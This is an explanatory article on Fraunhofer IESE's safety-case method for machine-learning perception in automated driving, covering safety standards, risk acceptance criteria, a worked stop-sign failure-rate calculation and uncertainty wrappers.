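# Fraunhofer IESE's safety cases for machine-learning components in automated driving

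## Why learned components need a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Automated cars depend on machine-learning (ML) components to perceive the road. The behaviour of an ML component comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Since 2018, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a software-engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany, have worked on how to write safety cases for these components, which their papers call "data-driven components".

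*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through a detailed example of a camera component whose only job is to report whether an image of the road ahead shows a stop sign. The car uses that report to decide whether to stop at the junction. If the component reports a sign where there is none, the car stops for no reason and might get hit from behind. If it misses a real sign, the car may drive into crossing traffic. In the example, only a missed sign counts as a safety-related failure, meaning a wrong output that could contribute to harm.

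### No complete specification, and so no proof

Engineers specify what a brake controller must do and then check the program against that specification. As Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki explained in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the functional-safety standard for road vehicles assumes that every component has a full specification, so that engineers can trace its behaviour back to the hazards it must avoid. An ML component has a set of training examples instead, and no such set is complete. "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" they ask. Rules only partly capture categories like this, which people learn partly from examples.

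Traffic law fixes the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign, but the component has to recognise the sign from pixels. Nobody can write out every pattern of pixels that shows a stop sign at dusk, under snow or half hidden by a delivery van.

Developers can still write some rules. Salay and colleagues suggest that a system could reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) later proposed rewording ISO 26262 to require the strongest partial specification that developers can write, and noted that developers can also specify the training and testing data. A partial specification is worth writing, but it catches absurd outputs without establishing whether the component finds the signs it should find.

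Mathematical proof has the same problem. One can prove that a small change in brightness will not change the component's answer for a particular image, but not that the component recognises stop signs, because nobody has defined that mathematically. A stronger proof tool would not supply the definition. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that formal safety proofs are not to be expected for complex AI systems at this stage. They add that developers often adapt a general model to a specific task by training it further, which changes its weights and invalidates any earlier verification.

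### What the standards ask of software

ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions. Both standards rate the hazard first and then prescribe the safety work. Under ISO 26262, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. For a missed stop sign, they would consider how badly a side-on collision hurts people, how often the car meets such junctions, and whether anyone could still prevent the crash. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and tables recommend techniques for each level. At level C, for example, the error-handling table highly recommends that the software degrade gracefully when something fails. At level D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

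The software techniques in ISO 26262's tables are meant for code. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 listed for single software units and found that some carry over to a neural network, some need adapting, and some do not apply, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022; Klaes is another spelling of Kläs) explain why they doubt that new tables for machine learning would solve the problem. The new measures should work as well for ML as the old ones do for ordinary software, but the standards don't specify how well the old ones work. IEC 61508 sets target failure probabilities for a safety function as a whole, but engineers apply them only to random hardware faults. A worn chip fails at random, whereas a program with a bug fails every time the same input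 comes up, so the standards class all software faults as systematic and assign them no failure probability.

Strictly speaking, the stop-sign component is also systematic, because in the same state it gives the same answer to the same image. Kläs and colleagues still want a failure probability for it, and their reasoning is sound. Which images the component encounters on the road is a matter of chance. Developers will not remove every fault from a learned model, but tests can estimate how often traffic will trigger the remaining ones.

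Adler and Klaes compare typical classifiers with the strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, at which a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. They put the classifiers, even after many of the usual precautions, at between one error in ten and one in a thousand. The gap looks wide partly because they chose the strictest level, since the two lowest levels together cover exactly the classifiers' range. But those limits are for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. For functions in frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even its lowest level allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. A component that missed one stop sign in a thousand, in a car that passed one an hour, would exceed that limit a hundredfold if every miss were dangerous.

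Safety standards have changed since IESE began its work. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for instance when a sensor works as designed but cannot detect its surroundings well enough. Neither it nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). The paper finds the fullest guidance on machine learning in ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document that extends the two older standards to AI and helps developers build safety claims for it. But the paper concludes that the existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

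### The parts of a safety case

Adler and Klaes propose making developers argue, for each product, that the measures they chose are enough, rather than continuing to look for a universal table of measures. Nuclear, railway and medical engineers already make such arguments. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety; other assurance cases can concern fairness or security.

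For the stop-sign component, the top claim might be that the component is safe enough for use in this car on public roads in Germany. Nobody can check that directly, so a reasoning step connects it to sub-claims that are easier to check. For instance, the engineers might argue that the component is safe enough if it misses stop signs no more often than the car's design can tolerate. The two sub-claims are then that they derived the tolerable rate correctly from what the whole car has to achieve, and that the component stays within that rate. Each may need further reasoning steps and smaller claims, until every branch ends in evidence, such as a test report on stop-sign images that the developers kept out of training.

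Assumptions are the conditions under which a reasoning step holds. One assumption here would be that the camera in the finished car delivers images as sharp as those in the test. Many engineers draw the whole tree in the Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language with a fixed symbol for each kind of element.

Writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Kläs give a more familiar example. A product is safe only if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable with adequate insulation. This reasoning is ordinary, but a safety case lets a reviewer see it. When a company follows a standard, the argument for why the prescribed techniques make the product safe remains unwritten, known only to the people who wrote the standard. That argument may rest on an assumption that no longer holds, such as that safety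 functions are simple.

Written assumptions also let companies connect their safety cases. The maker of the stop-sign component assumes sharp images, and the camera supplier can defend that assumption as a claim in its own safety case. The user is responsible for meeting other assumptions. Adler and Klaes mention an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works only if the heat shows through their clothes, so the operator may have to restrict what people wear on site.

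*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. A related problem came up at the workshop that Adler and Klaes held with industry, insurers and standards bodies: two auditors should reach the same verdict on the same case, but no agreed criteria ensure this. Checklists are quicker and can be cheaper, and few people know both safety engineering and data science well. These objections are serious, but they matter less where no suitable checklist exists, which is roughly true of the stop-sign component.

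On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. The manufacturer has to make that case for the whole driving system, and an argument about one ML component would be a small part of it.

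### Where a test result holds

The top claim above depends heavily on the words "on public roads in Germany", which give the component's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a single component, IESE's papers use the term "target application scope" instead.

A test covers only a sample of the situations a component will face. If developers collect images of stop signs from all over Germany, in the proportions in which cars encounter them, the share of signs the component misses is an estimate of how often it will miss signs in Germany. The component may do just as well in France, but the test doesn't show that it will. Driving there would be out-of-scope use, for which the safety case lacks its main piece of evidence.

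A car that stays in the same area can also leave its ODD because its surroundings change. Kläs and colleagues point out that Germany might redesign its stop signs, and that new types of buildings and road users will gradually change the scenes in which the signs appear. More testing cannot solve this problem, because the situations outside the ODD are endless and nobody can draw a representative sample of them. Developers therefore face a trade-off when they set the boundary, because a narrow ODD is easier to sample well but a car will leave it more often.

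### How rare is rare enough

The sub-claim about a tolerable rate needs a risk acceptance criterion, which is a rule for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. IESE's researchers discuss four criteria that the car industry or other industries already use.

Under the first, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), developers must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be unreasonable. ALARP sets no fixed numerical limit, and it becomes stricter as technology improves.

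Under the criterion of minimum endogenous mortality, a technical system should not noticeably increase the risk of death that people already face. According to Kläs and colleagues, the target values in existing safety standards come from this criterion and are correspondingly strict.

The criterion "at least as good as existing systems", which engineers often call GAMAB after the French phrase, compares a new system with an earlier technical one. This works for a new railway signal but less well for a function that no machine has performed before.

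Positive risk balance requires that automated driving cause less harm on average than human driving, using the human driver as the benchmark because there is no existing machine to compare against. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that this criterion is gaining attention for automated driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both the EU regulation on automated driving systems and the older UN Regulation 157 take human performance as the baseline, although only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's ODD.

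Sources differ on which human driver to compare an automated car with. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a state-of-the-art car under human control. An industry white paper quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the average human driver. A new car with automatic emergency braking is harder to outperform than the average driver in the average car, so the two comparisons can set different targets under the same name.

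The criteria can also contradict each other. Suppose that human drivers injure ten people in every hundred million crossings of stop-sign junctions, and that a fleet of automated cars injures six. The fleet has a positive risk balance. But if the manufacturer could reduce the six injuries to three with a small software change that checks the camera's output against a map of known stop signs, the fleet is not yet acceptable under ALARP, because the manufacturer has not made an easy improvement. IESE therefore requires both kinds of test, in an argument with two branches.

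### Fraunhofer IESE and its papers

Fraunhofer IESE, the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, does applied research, much of it for paying customers. It has existed since 1996, according to its *Anniversary* page.

Readers easily confuse Fraunhofer IESE with Fraunhofer IKS, the Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Fraunhofer IKS's *New Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS* introduces IKS as the successor to an older institute for embedded systems. IKS also writes about safety cases for AI and has its own framework, SAFE AI. According to Fraunhofer IESE (2024), the two institutes and the University of York were partners in LOPAAS, a three-year project on safety architectures for autonomous systems whose results went into ISO/PAS 8800. York also developed AMLAS, the best-known alternative to IESE's method.

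Michael Kläs, Rasmus Adler, Jan Reich, Lisa Jöckel and Janek Groß appear repeatedly on the IESE papers. Kläs is first author of most of the central papers. Adler managed IESE's part of LOPAAS. Reich heads the institute's safety engineering department, whose current work includes determining which safety evidence remains valid after a software update, according to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026).

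Fraunhofer IESE developed the method in stages. In 2018 Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer sorted the reasons why a model's output may be wrong into three groups: imperfect model fit, flawed data, and use outside the model's scope. In 2019 Kläs and Lena Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper, an add-on that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, and Kläs and Jöckel turned it into a framework in 2020. All five published the argument with two branches in 2021. The stop-sign paper of 2022 gives the mathematics for one of the branches.

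## IESE's argument from two tests of acceptable risk

In IESE's 2021 proposal, the top claim of the safety case is that the ML component is sufficiently safe. Engineers support it with two claims, which they argue separately. The first is that the risk from the component is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The second is that the component meets, at a stated level of confidence, a quantitative safety target, which is the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous failure.

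Adler and Kläs explain in KAN's *Safety in AI systems* that the proposal came out of ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI. The IESE researchers had reviewed earlier safety-case patterns for machine learning and concluded that these either left the risk acceptance criterion unstated or mixed several criteria together. That made it hard to connect measurements with safety claims. For instance, engineers can measure what share of a neural network's units the test images activate, but nobody knows what share would make a car safe.

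The researchers' example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory. A human forklift driver notices whether people nearby have seen the forklift and are giving way. To drive as flexibly, the driverless vehicle needs an ML component that recognises such gestures. The dangerous failure is detecting a right-of-way signal that nobody gave. Under the target branch, engineers must show that this happens in at most one in N cases. The researchers did not specify N because it depends on the vehicle and its surroundings.

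### Why one criterion is not enough

A state-of-the-art traffic-sign recogniser might miss one stop sign in 200. A car that relied on it would regularly ignore other people's right of way, even if the developers had done everything practicable to reduce the risk. If ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) were the only test, that car would be allowed on the road.

A target alone can be too lenient. Kläs and colleagues describe a new safety warning against operator mistakes whose risk is so low that industry has always accepted them without any warning. A warning that often fails to sound is still better than none, so its target can be far looser than those in IEC 61508. With only that target to meet, a developer could stop at a poor model even if a much better one cost little more, which ALARP does not allow.

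The developer therefore has to keep investing until both claims hold. To meet the target, the component's true failure rate must be somewhat below the limit, because a finite test can show that the rate is below the limit only if there is some margin. If meeting the target costs more than is reasonably practicable, the developer can spend the extra money or drop the product, but cannot relax the target.

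### Which phases support which branch

The proposal divides the life of a component into five phases and assigns each to one branch or both.

| Phase | Support for the ALARP claim | Support for the target claim |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines the task, the ODD and the quality requirements | Defines the target and the ODD in which it applies |
| Construction | Developers improve the model until further gains are not worth the cost | None |
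| Analysis | Developers look for weaknesses they can fix | None |
| Testing | None | Unseen data show whether failures are rare enough |
| Operation | Field data lead to improvements, and doubtful outputs trigger precautions | Monitors detect use outside the ODD |

In both analysis and testing, the developers run the model on images and count its mistakes. In analysis, they then use the mistakes to change the model. The changed model may do better on those images than on new ones, so the count is no longer evidence of how it will perform on the road. Testing therefore needs images that were not used in construction or analysis. If a team repairs the model after a failed test, it has in effect used its test data for analysis and needs a new set.

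The researchers think fixed thresholds make little sense for construction, and they would not prescribe a type of network or a minimum number of training rounds. Instead, they think developers should keep searching for better training settings as long as the model improves by a reasonable amount. This is practical advice, but gains can also stop because a team has tried only one kind of model, and an auditor would have to know the alternatives to notice.

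### Expected objections and the ExamAI workshop

The researchers expected critics to make a similar point about ALARP, that engineers do not yet know which measures work best, alone or in combination. They also expected the objection that too little practical experience supports the quantitative claim. They reply to both objections that manufacturers should collect data during operation and use it to check the reasoning, until there is enough knowledge to include in standards. This helps later products more than the first product, which goes on the road before anyone has the data.

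Certification would change too. A certification body that checks a product against a list can say that it vouches only for compliance with the standard. If it accepts a safety case, it accepts the argument that the product is safe, and judging that argument takes far more expertise.

*KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen* (Beining, 2021), a policy paper from ExamAI, draws on interviews and a project workshop. Beining thanks experts from the testing companies DEKRA and TÜV, the car supplier Continental, the sensor maker Sick, the trade union IG Metall and several public authorities, among others. She supports using safety cases until standards for AI exist, mainly because no alternative offers enough evidence for safety-critical uses, but she has substantial reservations. Experts agree that the approach is suitable but not on how to structure the argument. The machine's manufacturer, the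 supplier of the ML component and the operator have to write it together, which is expensive, especially for small firms. An auditor without experience of the application could also too readily accept an argument that merely sounds coherent.

Beining adds that nobody can settle the safety of an AI system when it goes on sale. The people who wrote its safety case may have overlooked something or assumed too much, or the surroundings may change, so someone has to keep monitoring the product. This agrees with IESE's reply to its critics. But companies usually keep their safety cases secret, which slows the shared learning that reply depends on. The paper is also not an independent assessment, since IESE was a partner in ExamAI and Adler, Kläs and Jöckel commented on the text.

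### The stop-sign calculation

The 2021 proposal did not include a method for combining the evidence for the target. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues presented one in *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* at the SafeAI workshop on 1 March 2022. Their longer paper develops it for the stop-sign component.

The target, T, is 0.002, meaning that the component may miss the stop sign without giving a warning in at most two of every thousand images that show one. The confidence level is 0.9999, so a component whose true rate of silent misses is worse than the target should pass the test no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The figures are illustrative. A silent miss need not cause an accident, because the rest of the car may have other information about the junction.

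Let V be the probability of a silent miss, and let m be the upper confidence limit on the miss rate, calculated from the test. If the car never leaves its ODD and nothing monitors the component, then at the stated confidence

V ≤ m

and the engineers need m ≤ T. A component with a true miss rate of exactly 0.002 would miss 200 signs in 100,000 test images on average, and sometimes fewer by luck. Kläs and colleagues therefore allow fewer than 149 misses, a result that such a component would achieve only about once in 10,000 tests.

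The next step adds out-of-scope use. Let o be the probability that the car is outside its ODD when it uses the component. Nobody can test the component representatively there, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails:

V ≤ m(1 − o) + o

To keep V within the target, m must not exceed (T − o)/(1 − o). In the example, o is 0.0005, an estimate from past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which Germany has changed its signs. This lowers the limit on m to 0.0015, which allows roughly 106 misses. The estimate of o rises over time as streets and signs change, so the result holds only up to a chosen date.

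A runtime monitor can win some of this back. If it flags an output as doubtful, the car can slow down, switch to a simpler algorithm or ask the driver to take over. Let d be the probability that the monitor catches a miss within the ODD:

V ≤ m(1 − o)(1 − d) + o

In the example, the monitor catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%. Because 200 is a small sample, the lower confidence limit is only about 0.30, and the researchers use that for d. The limit on m rises to 0.0021. (The preprint leaves the factor 1 − o out of the detection term, which credits the monitor with slightly too much, but the difference vanishes in rounding.)

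A GPS check can tell whether the car has left Germany. The researchers suppose that half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and that the check recognises 99% of it. The share of out-of-scope use that the car detects, g, is then 0.495:

V ≤ m(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − g)

The limit on m rises again, to 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues also recommend software that checks whether an image looks unlike the test data, as a last line of defence. They do not count its effect in the calculation because nobody has a representative sample from outside the ODD on which to measure its detection rate.

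The last term covers label faults, which are incorrect labels in the test data. Let e be the probability that a label is wrong. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a miss, so engineers replace m with m + e in each formula. If e is 0.001, every limit drops by 0.001. If testing is the only evidence, the component must then miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

| What the calculation includes | Highest m allowed, perfect labels | Highest m allowed, label-fault rate 0.001 |
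|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also runtime detection of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With label faults included, the monitor and the GPS check together triple the limit, from 0.0005 to 0.0015.

The component in the example would still fail. Its 200 misses in 100,000 images give an upper limit of about 0.0026, which is above every figure in the table. Even with perfect labels and both runtime measures, V could be as high as 0.0021.

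### How far the figures hold

The result depends heavily on o, which rests partly on expert judgement. If o were 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the limit in the table's second row would fall from 0.0015 to 0.0010 with perfect labels. At 0.002, even a component that never missed a sign within its ODD would fail the test. The assumption that the component always fails outside its ODD gives some protection. If it failed in only one out-of-scope use in ten, the car could leave its ODD ten times as often as estimated for the same risk. But nobody has measured how often the car leaves its ODD or how often the component fails there. Kläs and colleagues ask for estimates pessimistic enough to match the confidence level, but no one could check that an expert's estimates are wrong only once in 10,000 times.

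A smaller problem is that the confidence level of 0.9999 applies to each limit separately, while the full formula combines five quantities. Engineers can therefore be sure only that all five limits hold together with confidence 0.9995. They can fix this by requiring more confidence in each limit, which lowers the 149 by only about five.

Dependence between images is a bigger problem. The confidence interval is calculated as if every image were an independent trial, but a car takes many pictures of the same sign as it approaches. In the training data of the *GTSRB dataset*, a well-known German benchmark from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, images come in groups of 30 that show one physical sign. A test set of 100,000 images built that way would contain only about 3,300 signs. If the component got all 30 images of a sign right or all 30 wrong, the test would amount to about 3,300 independent trials,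 and even a perfect score would give an upper limit of 0.0028, above the target. Real images are less strongly correlated than that, but engineers should count signs and drives as well as images. Kläs and colleagues list this correlation as a threat to the test data and leave estimating its size to later work.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a different, Bayesian method to show that even a suspicion of dependence between tests can matter. In one example, an assessor starts 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but has some doubt that the tests are independent. As the system passes more tests, the assessor's confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands first rises and then falls. This is because a very long run of successes can also mean that the tests were too easy or that the check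 overlooked failures. In tests of the stop-sign component, wrong labels can cause failures to be overlooked in this way.

Wrong labels also weaken the case for crediting the monitor. By replacing m with m + e throughout, Kläs and colleagues assume that the monitor catches hidden misses as often as visible ones, although its catch rate could be measured only on visible ones. They note that images that are hard to label are often hard for the model too, and the monitor may also perform poorly on them. Without credit for hidden misses, the limit in the table's last row falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011, and the limit in the row above falls from 0.0011 to 0.0007.

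The test uses only images with stop signs. If engineers select these by their labels, the test omits any sign that the labeller overlooked. The label-fault rate e therefore has to be the share of real stop-sign images with a wrong label. If it were measured over all road images, most of which show no stop sign, it could be much too low.

The formula also does not account for false alarms. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every miss, so d would equal 1, but the car would constantly brake or signal its driver to take over.

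An average over the whole ODD can also hide dangerous conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a paper from Fraunhofer IKS, reports tests of an object detector on a large set of driving images. The detector found 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two cases are too few to give a precise rate or noticeably change the average. Herd and colleagues propose a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, weighted by how often the car encounters that combination. IESE's formula could work the same way, but each combination would need its own test data.

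The amount of data becomes the main obstacle when the target is stricter. If a test shows no failures at all, the number of independent samples, n, needed to demonstrate a failure rate of at most p with confidence C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 0.9999 confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.002 takes about 4,600 samples with no failures. For a rate of one in a million, it takes about 9.2 million samples with no failures, or about 11.8 million with one failure.

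Combining two detectors allows each to meet a looser target only if the two rarely fail on the same images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that showing better-than-human performance would take at least 36.9 billion frames of test data, even for two systems with almost uncorrelated errors. Correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and engineers would need further tests to show that their detectors have one that low.

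## Evidence from test data and from operation

Every number in the stop-sign calculation comes from a dataset, a monitor or an expert's estimate. Kläs and colleagues require that the developers did not use the test data to build or tune the model, that the images are representative of the ODD, and that the labels are correct.

Splitting the images at random does not meet the first demand, because pictures of the same physical sign look alike and will end up in both the training and test data. In their experiments, IESE's researchers keep all images of one sign, or of one simulated drive, in the same dataset.

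A representative test set contains each condition in the proportion the car encounters it, so it may include few examples of rare conditions. If 1% of encounters with stop signs happen in heavy snow, about 1,000 of 100,000 test images should show heavy snow. A team that collects 20,000 snowy images learns more about performance in snow, but must weight the results to get a miss rate for German roads. Developers can use any proportion of snowy images in the training data.

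Labels are most often wrong on difficult images. Deleting every image on which a team's labellers disagree would make the test easier than real driving, which would violate the second demand.

Kläs and colleagues argue that the calculation has to include the faults that remain in the data, even after developers have cleaned it as far as was reasonably practicable. In the researchers' experience, data good enough to justify ignoring these faults would cost far more than is reasonable. They have worked out how to include the faults only for wrong labels, and leave biased and incomplete datasets to later work.

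### Documenting the search for wrong labels

Safety engineers draw safety cases in special software that the data scientists who test the model rarely know. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) present pyAC, a framework they developed with the University of York and the machine-tool maker TRUMPF. It uses Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and the code's output.

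Their example starts with a claim that the developers have reduced faults in the test data as far as reasonably practicable. One sub-claim concerns correct labels. The notebook for that claim links to a measure, finding and revising wrong labels, and the measure links to a "blueprint" with step-by-step instructions. This blueprint uses confident learning, a technique that compares a model's predictions with the labels to find labels that are probably wrong. A person checks the suspicious traffic-sign images and corrects their labels where necessary. The data scientist then writes a conclusion about how far the result supports the claim, and the framework stores it with the versions of the data and the model so that an assessor can repeat the steps.

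Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the process but do not report how many wrong labels it found. The search also supports only the ALARP branch. It should lower the label-fault rate, but it does not establish the upper limit on the remaining rate that the target branch requires. Several people could relabel a random sample to establish that limit. To show with 0.9999 confidence that at most one label in 1,000 is wrong, they would have to check about 9,200 images and find no wrong labels.

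### Adding rain, darkness and dirt

Some conditions are too rare to photograph in sufficient numbers, so Lisa Jöckel and Michael Kläs built a framework that adds them to real images. They presented it in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (2019). On IESE's blog, Jöckel and Seifert explain why this is difficult. If every rainy image has the same vertical lines, the model may learn the lines. Raindrops must appear behind dirt on the lens. At night, a sign shines in the headlights, except where it is dirty, while its background stays dark.

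They also asked ChatGPT 4o to make the same changes. The rain and haze it added looked acceptable, but it darkened both the sign and the background, and the dirt it added had no visible effect. The model dates from 2024, and newer image generators may do better, but developers would still have less control over the result than with ordinary image processing.

Realistic images also have to appear in realistic proportions. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) combined German weather records with street locations to get 2.7 million plausible situations. They drew situations at random and added up to nine defects to the images, including rain, haze, glare, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. For training, they instead applied each defect at low, medium and high intensity. Drawing from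 the situations gives a test set plausible weather, but the added rain varies only as much as its programmers made it vary.

### How the uncertainty wrapper works

A test of this kind yields one error rate for the whole ODD. The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach presented in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), gives each output its own error rate. It leaves the model unchanged and can use information that the model does not receive, such as a rain sensor's reading.

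The estimate covers all three sources of error from Kläs and Vollmer's 2018 classification, which the wrapper papers call model fit, input quality and scope compliance (whether the car is inside its ODD). *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, illustrates this with a network that reports a 50 km/h sign. The wrapper's upper limit on the probability of error is 0.2% on a dry day at a location in Mannheim, 1.7% in heavy rain at the same location, and 100% for a car in New York, which is outside the ODD.

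To build a wrapper, developers choose factors that might affect the model, such as rain, darkness and distance, and a way to measure each while the vehicle is driving. They run the model on a set of images and record which outputs are wrong. An algorithm uses these records to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the sign is more than 12 metres away. The questions sort the images into groups so that images in the same group are about equally likely to cause an error. An expert can read the tree and object to a question that makes no sense.

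The algorithm chose the groups to suit those particular images, so the groups' error rates may be too low. The developers therefore sort a fresh, representative set of images into the same groups, count the errors again and calculate an upper confidence limit for each group's error rate.

Suppose 2,000 of the fresh images fall into the group "dry, daylight, nearer than 12 metres", and the model gets 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, and the upper limit at 99.9% confidence is about 1.2%. The wrapper attaches this limit to every later output in the group. With one error in 200 images, the observed rate would again be 0.5%, but the limit would be 4.5%. With no errors in 200 images, the limit would still be 3.4%.

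The last step accounts for scope compliance in the same way as the stop-sign calculation. If the limit for the group is 0.012 and the probability that the car is outside its ODD is 0.001, the combined uncertainty is about 0.013.

The limit applies to the group as a whole, not to each image. If low sun causes model errors and none of the factors measures it, an image full of glare gets the same 1.2% limit as a clear one in the same group. The confidence level applies to each limit separately, as in the stop-sign calculation, so with 50 groups at 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 5%.

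A decision tree's uncertainty estimate can also jump when the input barely changes. In an example from Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), a pedestrian at a distance of 11.450 metres gets an uncertainty of 16%, and one at 11.451 metres gets 43%. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on about 400,000 simulated cases, using YOLOv3, an object detector that they had not tuned and that failed in roughly 28% of the cases. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none), so lower is better. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored slightly better than the single tree, at 0.119 against 0.122. But the smoother methods were more overconfident, which is a bigger problem for a safety case than abrupt jumps. With the random forest, the part of the score that comes from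 underestimating the probability of an error rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.059, and the other four methods were even more overconfident.

### Tests on traffic signs and blood cells

A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches. Groß and colleagues used this in a 2023 study. They split 1,307 image series from the German traffic-sign benchmark into sets for training, calibration and testing. A small neural network classified each image, and a majority vote over the images so far gave the current answer. In test series of ten images, voting reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. By the tenth image, the error rate with voting was 3.69%, partly because the sign was larger by then.

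The uncertainty of the vote is hard to estimate. If three images each have a 10% chance of error, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1%, but this is valid only if the errors are independent, and rain that degrades one image usually degrades the next. The researchers compared multiplication and two other simple rules with an extended wrapper, whose decision tree also considers how many earlier answers agree with the vote and how certain they were.

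| How the uncertainty is estimated | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, ordinary wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, estimates multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

With the extended wrapper, 65.9% of the cases fell under the lowest limit, an error probability of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. Suppose a car trusted only these outputs and flagged the rest as doubtful. At most 0.47% of all outputs would then be wrong without a warning, so the flags would catch more than nine-tenths of the errors. That is a strong result for such a simple monitor. But the car would doubt every third reading, and 0.47% is still more than twice the illustrative target of 0.2% for missed stop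 signs. (The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the study counted every kind of misclassification.)

The limit of 0.72% also depends on how many independent cases the calibration set contained. The set had 392 series of real sign images, each in 28 versions with different weather. If only the series counted as independent trials, a group that included all 392 and had no errors would still have a limit of 1.7%. The actual number of independent cases lies between the number of series and the number of versions in total, because new weather makes a case partly new. The wrapper showed no overconfidence on the 392 test series, which is reassuring, although they come from the same benchmark.

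Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. It gives a set of answers, such as "30 or 50 km/h", that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of one answer with an error probability. The guarantee normally holds on average over all cases, so the sets may contain the right answer more often than the chosen probability in sunshine and less often in fog. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that the wrapper gave more reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to individual cases and came closest to the chosen probability under each condition. A planner that can slow down for the lower of two possible speed limits could use such a set directly.

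In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues applied the wrapper to networks that identify cell types in blood samples. More elaborate quality factors helped with some cell types, but not with B cells and T cells, which the networks already identified very accurately. The same may happen in cars, since a component accurate enough to meet a strict target makes few errors from which to learn the groups.

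The driving models in these experiments are small and old by current standards; YOLOv3 came out in 2018. The sign classifier received images already cropped to the sign, so the test excluded any sign that an earlier detector had missed. Some newer driving systems use one large network to turn camera images directly into a planned path. Many paths through a junction are acceptable, so developers would have to define which paths count as failures before a wrapper could estimate how often failures occur.

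Other groups have since applied their own methods to harder perception tasks. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues) gives intervals with guaranteed coverage for the bounding boxes of several objects in one image, and allows for the possibility that the detector has misclassified an object. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses the model, its data and current conditions such as fog and lighting to estimate confidence in an object detector for automated valet parking. This work shows that runtime estimates are possible for fuller driving tasks, but it does not test IESE's wrapper on them.

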